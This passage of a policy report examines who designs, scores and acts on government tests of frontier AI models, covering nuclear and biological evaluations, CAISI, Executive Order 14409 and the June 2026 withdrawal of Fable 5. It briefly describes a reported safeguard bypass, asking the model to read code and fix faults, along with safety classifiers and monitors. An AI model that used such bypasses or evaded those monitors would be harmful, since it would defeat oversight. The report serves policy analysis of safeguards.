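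Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Some Anthropic red-teamers, who did not know it was running, sent Claude deliberately dangerous prompts during routine work, and the classifier flagged those prompts. It also made a kind of mistake that had not appeared in the test: when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless.

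Anthropic decides what to do about a flagged conversation. NNSA helped define what looks suspicious in general, but Anthropic describes no step at which the agency sees a customer's conversation or rules on it. Anthropic also decides how to respond to biological misuse. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked people trying to misuse its models, including for research that could have led to biological weapons.

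Other firms may copy the classifier, and Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also suggested that other firms work with NNSA as it had. Nothing requires them to do so, or requires NNSA and Anthropic to continue working together. In 2026, a wider dispute between Anthropic and the government threatened the work.

### What zero false positives can establish

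A clean result on a small test does not mean that the true error rate is zero. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of all harmless prompts. The chance that it flags none of *n* harmless prompts, if they are independent of one another, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

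The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With about 80 harmless prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/80, or 3.75 per cent.

Suppose that people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects in a month, and that 10 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Both numbers are invented. If the classifier catches 94.8 per cent of real attempts, it will flag nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on an error rate that the test could not measure precisely.

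| True false-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 per cent (the upper bound) | 3,750 | About 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 per cent | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

A clean result on 80 prompts is compatible with every row of this table. To be confident that at least half the flags were real attempts, Anthropic would need a clean result on about 32,000 harmless prompts.

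The test does rule out a very crude classifier. If a classifier flagged a tenth of all harmless nuclear questions, perhaps because it reacted to the word "uranium", it would have less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake. Such a filter would make Claude annoying for nuclear engineers and their students.

However, the 3.75 per cent bound holds only if real conversations resemble the artificial ones. Anthropic found that real traffic was more complex and surprising than its test data, and the false alarms about the Middle East are an example. The company has not published the false-positive rate in deployment.

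If the second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept all the real attempts, the 3,750 false alarms in the worst case would fall to about 38. About one in five of the remaining flags would be real, and a small team could read them all. The safeguard may therefore depend as much on Anthropic's own review process, which has no published error rates, as on the classifier that NNSA helped to check.

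The detection rate is also uncertain. The test used only about 220 harmful prompts, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 91 to 97 per cent. That range applies only to prompts like those in the test. A government weapons programme could try many phrasings until one got through, and testing with artificial prompts, however many, cannot establish an upper limit on how often that would work.

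### Los Alamos's biological experiment with OpenAI

Biological hazard tests usually focus on "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model than without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study in which 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students, answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4, which gave them a mild uplift. But someone who knows the steps of a procedure may not be able to carry them out, so OpenAI then wanted a test in a real laboratory.

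When the two partners announced the project in July 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that experts and novices would attempt standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, which could see their equipment through a camera and talk to them. The tasks would be safe proxies, meaning harmless work that needs some of the same skills as dangerous work, and might include putting foreign genes into an organism, growing cells and separating them. The researchers would measure how much the model improved task completion and accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first task would be to get *E. coli* to produce insulin.

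Both sides helped choose the subject. An executive order by President Biden had asked the Energy Department's laboratories to help evaluate the biological capabilities of frontier models, and Los Alamos had set up a group to study AI risks. But Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the work would also follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the firm's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, so a government laboratory was designing a test partly around a company's definition of the risk.

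The laboratory published its results in December 2025. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study than originally planned. Its ten participants were all Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers dropped the camera and voice after early volunteers found them distracting. The model had also repeatedly given instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which gave written answers.

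The researchers randomly divided the ten participants into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use ChatGPT. Each participant received the same equipment and materials, including a ring of DNA with the gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Over about three days, they had to insert the DNA into *E. coli*, grow the bacteria, make them produce the protein and prepare a sample. Laboratory staff then used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check the sample for the protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

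| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with ChatGPT did better on every measure, but ten people are too few for that to mean much. Five of them produced the protein. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a random division would still have put at least three of those five in the ChatGPT group half the time. The gap on the first attempt is slightly stronger evidence, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about one time in four.

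Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and do not claim a statistically significant result. They also acknowledge that the task was too easy to be a good test, because most people without the model could do it. A specialist made the task even easier by giving brief guidance to participants who got stuck, which an isolated amateur would not have.

The researchers argue that they learned more from watching people use the model than from the success rates. For example, novices depended on the model for instructions about specific equipment, which the earlier version had gotten wrong. A firm might therefore reduce the risk by having its models refuse to explain how to operate certain common machines, though this would also inconvenience honest beginners.

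Los Alamos had more control over this experiment than NNSA had over the classifier test. It paid for the work from its own research budget, its review board approved the use of human subjects, and its staff ran the experiment and wrote the paper. OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT and technical help.

The experiment could not inform the release of the model, because OpenAI published the safety report for o1 in December 2024, a year before the laboratory's results appeared. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that this will usually happen. Such a study can take months, so they do not think it viable to run one for every new model. They recommend a few large studies, perhaps by a consortium, to find out exactly where models help people. Researchers could then use the findings to design cheaper tests to repeat on each new model.

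### Larger tests by private organisations

A private research group, Active Site, had already run a much larger experiment in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe substitute. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual filters for dangerous biology. Of that group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of steps, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

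The people with AI tended to get further before failing, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent). Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data do not rule out a small disadvantage.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that on computer-based tests, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with only the internet also answered four of the sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

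These findings are compatible, since one study measured correct answers and the other measured whether people could grow cells and produce a virus. But they show that a firm's view of the risk depends heavily on who writes the test. A firm that used only computer-based questions would conclude that its model was a serious danger in the hands of a novice, but it might have released the same model without special precautions if it had used only bench work. The bench results are also becoming dated, since they come from mid-2025 models.

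The firms' own recent tests rely heavily on private contractors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, using tasks developed with SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno Therapeutics for the biological ones. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

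The card has no section on nuclear weapons, but this does not mean that NNSA has stopped testing Claude, because Anthropic kept the results of the earlier tests private too. CAISI and the National Security Agency also test models, mainly under separate government arrangements for examining them around release.

### Who held each decision

The table shows who made each of the four decisions in the main cases. Where two parties shared a decision, it is sometimes unclear how much say each had.

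| Case | Chose the hazard | Wrote the test | Scored it | Could act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, 2024–25 | NNSA and Anthropic | NNSA | NNSA | Anthropic |
| The nuclear classifier, 2025 | NNSA and Anthropic | Anthropic, from NNSA's indicators and examples | Anthropic, with NNSA checking the labels | Anthropic |
| Los Alamos's experiment with ChatGPT, 2024–25 | OpenAI and Los Alamos | Los Alamos, with technical help from OpenAI | Los Alamos | OpenAI |
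| OpenAI's nuclear tests of o1, 2024 | OpenAI | A researcher at MIT and experts whom OpenAI selected | The experts, using OpenAI's risk levels | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and private contractors | Outside experts, Anthropic and automated graders | Anthropic |

Choosing which hazards to test can matter more than designing the tests or judging the results, because a hazard that is never tested produces no results to judge. OpenAI gave o1 a formal rating for nuclear and radiological risk. By the time it published the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI had revised its framework and was tracking three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It could still test for nuclear risk, but it had removed that risk from the list that its internal Safety Advisory Group formally judges. OpenAI did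 not need the Energy Department's consent for this change, even though it had said a few months earlier that such a test could be complete only if it worked with the department.

Experts can disagree when they score the same model. When Anthropic asked three chemists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few scorers, the result could depend on who was asked.

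Whoever sets the threshold for a test can also change it. SecureBio's test measures whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic set the threshold at a fully workable design for at least one virus that evaded several screening methods. In the 2026 card, even the lower of two levels of concern required the model to meet every criterion for all ten viruses in the test. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one virus. This result is far below the new threshold, but it would have been close to the old one and might have passed it.

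No outside body had to approve the new mark, though there may be good reasons for the change. Anthropic had also revised the scoring criteria, and it plans to drop the test because it doubts that success on it predicts whether a design would work in real life. The new mark probably had little effect on the outcome, because Anthropic treated the model as potentially dangerous based on other evidence and restricted its help with biology.

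No published agreement gives NNSA or Los Alamos the power to delay or stop a release because of test results. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that regulators and designers do not currently use uplift studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. If the laboratory's experts found a serious danger, they could warn the firm and their own superiors in the department, but these partnerships alone would not prevent the firm from releasing the model.

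## Who decides which models the government tests before release, and what follows?

NNSA's nuclear tests and the Los Alamos experiment each began as a partnership with a single firm. CAISI runs a broader programme for the Commerce Department, examining models from at least five firms, often before release. It has no published power to stop a release either. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its launch. Firms now have to weigh that precedent whenever the government asks them to cooperate voluntarily.

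### The agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI signed CAISI's first two agreements, both memoranda of understanding, in August 2024. The agreements covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the firms. The announcement did not define a "major" model. A firm knows what it is about to release and CAISI usually does not, so in practice the firm probably decides when to offer a model for testing.

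By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Neither version appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which duties changed. On 5 May CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that firms had not yet released. NIST has not broken the total down by firm or hazard, and the total may include tests that CAISI ran after a model's release. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

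CAISI often receives versions of firms' models with reduced safeguards or none. The version that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or only trained to refuse. With the safeguards off, testers can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model. These tests don't show how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which was the subject of the government's dispute with Anthropic in June. Measuring that requires a separate test of the finished product.

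Laboratory experts take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes to advise on national security risks. Its members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories when the Commerce Department set it up in November 2024. Evaluators from the member agencies may join a test and regularly give feedback. Neither of the CAISI announcements mentions a vote on whether a model has passed, so a laboratory's specialists can improve a test without a formal say in its consequences.

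The public learns little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier firm. CAISI published some reports, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

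### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government and other important computers from attack. Section 3 covers testing frontier models.

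| Clause | What it provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3, opening | Three departments have 60 days to set up the system | The Treasury; the Defense Department, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| 3(a) | A classified benchmark measures cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials |
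| 3(b)(i) | A firm can ask whether a model it is developing meets the definition | The firm chooses to ask; the NSA director answers |
| 3(b)(ii) | The firm can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" | The firm |
| 3(b)(iii) | Selected partners get early access, mainly to protect critical infrastructure | The firm and the government together |
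| 3(c) | Nobody may read section 3 as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit | Not applicable |

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements or a separate partnership to test it. This gap may not matter much for the leading general-purpose models, since they tend to be strong at both. It matters more for specialised scientific models like those Genesis Mission teams are building at the laboratories.

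The NSA, which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks, has most of the authority. Its director helps design the benchmark and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch a mistake. NIST, and therefore CAISI, has a consulting role in setting up the system, but the order does not list it among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

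The Energy Department is neither a named lead nor a named consultee. It could take part only as one of the unspecified "other agencies" with which the leads must coordinate where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a related presidential memorandum of 5 June tells the Energy Secretary and several defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, possibly including joint testing. The memorandum gives the department a role in protecting models from theft and attack, but no say over which models count as covered.

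The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the firm releases it to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. The order does not require the firm to wait for the government's findings or act on them. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if important developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find a problem.

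Clause 3(c) is also narrower than it looks. It limits how officials may interpret section 3 but does not affect the powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. An official could therefore ignore the framework and look for another statute to stop a release. The Commerce Department had done so within ten days.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had extensive safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to find ways around Fable's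 safeguards.

On 12 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told White House officials that researchers had found one. The president agreed that it was a security risk, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS News. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

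Anthropic's older models kept working. But any laboratory using Fable 5 would have lost access to it, along with the other customers, because of a decision by a department that has no authority over the laboratories.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what came before the letter and how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused. He said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the technique was little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the faults, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

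Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do this, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had read the Amazon report also thought the government had overreacted. The administration had released few details of its own evidence.

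The administration still had some reason for caution. Fable was Mythos with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic itself did not consider Mythos safe for general release. An official who saw even a small hole in the safeguards might reasonably have feared a larger one. That fear would have justified an urgent investigation, but it is harder to see why it justified withdrawing the model from everyone before the investigation took place.

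### How the case ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited number of approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more ordinary programming requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", a better assessment of the old ones than the letter of 12 June had implied.

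Anthropic also promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on these promises in his letter of 30 June, which Baran (2026) describes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises.

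Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement. It promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work beside the government's testers, give the government computing power for its research, and quickly report serious bypasses of the safeguards. Much of this was familiar, since Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, but the penalty was new. The government would probably have had no remedy if Anthropic had broken its 2024 MOU, whereas Anthropic could lose the right to sell a model abroad if it broke the promises in Lutnick's letter.

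The case also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 would not have helped, because it measures a model's capabilities rather than the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. The government has not committed to using the scale, which would rate bypasses of the drafting firms' own products.

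### Whether export law covered the model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein says nobody had previously used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

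Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from all countries. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a law that fits the situation better, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

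The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The export rules cover sending technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreign national inside the United States. A Fable user types a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

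The department could reply that a rival can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access does give away the technology. Harvard Law Review disagrees, because the rules on releases inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source. Rozenshtein, who is somewhat more sympathetic to the government, thinks individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyber weapons, but he doubts that this could support a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters did not work. He also mentions that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

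Another company challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on them less likely. A firm that expects to win in court may still comply, because the letter applies immediately and a lawsuit takes months. Rivals may overtake its product in that time, so even an unlawful order can do most of its damage before a judge reviews it.

### The framework since August

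OpenAI was the next firm to receive a request. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The delay therefore lasted about 12 days, and no published order or statute required it.

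All this happened before the framework in Executive Order 14409 existed. The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials briefed a larger group of firms on the framework. Nvidia's staff attended, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the discussion included open-source models. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained.

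The order makes the benchmark classified, for good reasons. A public threshold would reveal to foreign governments which capabilities worry the United States, and a firm could train a model to score just below it. These reasons apply less well to the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, access and the choice of partners. A White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified but told Axios that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies had been invited. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, smaller developers complain that firms familiar with the rules get a head start on the others.

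It is mostly unknown how the framework has worked since then. Semafor had expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. The NSA has taken a leading role, and its deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating firms could share their models with foreign governments. The government does not appear to have announced any designation of a covered frontier model, or any refusal.

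Because of this secrecy, a laboratory's operating contractor that wants to install a new model cannot find out from public sources whether the NSA has designated it or what the testers found. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That might include a laboratory with cleared staff, but the order gives no laboratory a right to the assessments. The contractor may have to ask the firm, and the framework's nondisclosure rules may prevent the firm from answering.

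### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five firms in CAISI's announcements. Microsoft was, but it did not sign the accord.

The two-page accord is mainly about how firms supervise themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each firm should have controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensuring that models do not break into other systems. An internal team, then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, should check that the controls work. Finally, an independent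 committee of the firm's board should receive the reports and see that the firm fixes any problems.

The accord initially had no deadlines. The White House task force responsible for it agreed on some with the six firms at a meeting on 3 December. Each firm is to have its internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the firms also set a January date for board reviews.

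The firms appear to have the main role in writing the standards. In the accord, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Mascellino's account mentions no drafting role for CAISI or the Energy Department. The government can press for a stricter text through the task force, which has no stated power to impose one. Each firm also hires its own auditor and must do so a month before the standards are due, so the auditors will start work without knowing exactly what they are supposed to check.

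A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same problem, but the law sets the standards and a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord's main protection is that the auditor reports to independent board members as well as to management. This could help if a firm's executives wanted to hide a problem, but it would help less if the whole board thought a quick release was worth the risk, because the auditor cannot block a release and does not have to report its findings to the government or to a laboratory that uses the model.

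Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open turning its measures into law later.

### How voluntary is the testing?

The administration presents all of this as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Its defenders can point out that no firm is known to have suffered for declining a test. Sacks says the June letter was a last resort against a firm that would not fix a dangerous product, not a response to a refusal to cooperate in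 testing, and that the government withdrew it once the firm had fixed the product.

Critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. It worries that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies and punish others. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market group, shares the concern and asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" to use on American AI companies whenever someone reported a vulnerability.

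The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409 applies only to section 3 of the order, and the department acted under export law. This weakens the Center for American Progress's argument that the June letter contradicted the ban. A better conclusion is that the ban protects firms much less than its wording suggests. Before the letter, Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. That may well be true of a formal scheme, but the government did not need one, because it had an existing statute that was at least arguable and the firm could not wait.

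How voluntary the system is also depends on what the government asks for. Giving CAISI a model to test seems to be a real choice. Anthropic and OpenAI did it for almost two years before anyone threatened them, and they got free expert testing and some goodwill in return. Delaying a release is less clearly voluntary. OpenAI may have agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 because it shared the government's concerns or wanted good relations with a large customer, but it made the decision while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order. A firm has no practical choice once the Commerce Department demands that it withdraw a model like Fable.

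Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and CEPA, a foreign policy research group, even describes the model as cleared. The Commerce Department still acted within a day of a complaint from another company. Under an ordinary licensing law, a firm that passed the test would receive an approval that the government could revoke only with a reason and through a procedure. Under the present system, a firm can do everything asked of it and still have no such protection. This may be why Anthropic has asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear rules.

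The Commerce Department has less leverage over firms that publish their models' weights. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. To stop a dangerous open model, the government would have to find the danger and act before the release, and it would still need the developer to agree to a test.

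## Who decides what laboratory staff may use a model for?

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network so that staff could use the model for work they could not discuss with the public version of ChatGPT. AI firms forbid ordinary customers to develop weapons of mass destruction with their models. Three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons share Venado, so the ordinary rules could not apply unchanged, and someone had to decide which rules would apply instead.

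### The review that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. One paragraph covers the laboratories' nuclear security programme, which OpenAI described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI called this use "highly consequential" and said its support would come with "careful and selective review of use cases" and AI safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

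This wording does not specify who conducts the review. OpenAI might approve each project, laboratory managers might approve projects after hearing OpenAI's advice, or the two sides might have agreed on a list in advance. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if it and the laboratory disagreed, or whether the review covered warhead design as well as the security of nuclear materials. The laboratory's announcement on the same day did not mention a review.

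A veto over individual projects seems unlikely, because OpenAI would have struggled to use one well. A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but the laboratory still decides who needs to know about a particular project. OpenAI's cleared researchers would see what the laboratory chose to show them, and they could not pass the details on to most of their colleagues. They could still explain how the model tends to fail or suggest how to check its answers. But if the researchers thought a project was unwise, OpenAI's executives would have to act on their word without hearing the full reasons.

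### What a firm can see or refuse on a classified system

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public description of a firm's position after it hands over a model. The lawsuit is about Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The order concerns the Defense Department's systems, but a firm should be in much the same position when its model runs on a laboratory computer on an isolated network.

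Once Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its contractors, the company cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic has a usage policy, but the court called it a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means of enforcing.

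A firm has more influence before it delivers the model, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on an isolated machine. The firm can also withhold the next version, which is probably its strongest source of influence over a laboratory because models go out of date quickly. Few Los Alamos scientists would want to keep using a model from early 2025, even though the laboratory could run it indefinitely.

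The firm mostly has to find out whether a customer is keeping its promises by asking. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described this as a problem for every firm that sells to the military, and one of its sources called safe deployment and later oversight "the whole game". Asking can also be risky. One of the Pentagon's complaints against Anthropic was that an executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

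NNSA now has another place to run such models. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that was the first authorised for secret Restricted Data across the agency's sites. It will connect the weapons laboratories with the plants that make the weapons, and will run NNSA's first projects for the Genesis Mission. NNSA did not name any AI models or describe rules for using them.

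The cloud could move decisions from the laboratories to NNSA. On Venado, Los Alamos's operating contractor manages the accounts and the software. On a shared cloud, NNSA could set one list of permitted uses for every site and keep one set of logs. It could also replace one firm's model with another's more easily than a laboratory could if it had built its own system around a single model. The cloud would not by itself let a model's developer see what laboratory staff do, since NNSA keeps it separate from commercial systems. Amazon would have some influence, though. On the Pentagon's systems, cloud companies and the department test each new version of Claude before anyone may use it for real work.

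### The Pentagon's demand for every lawful use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many things that ordinary customers could not do, including conducting offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

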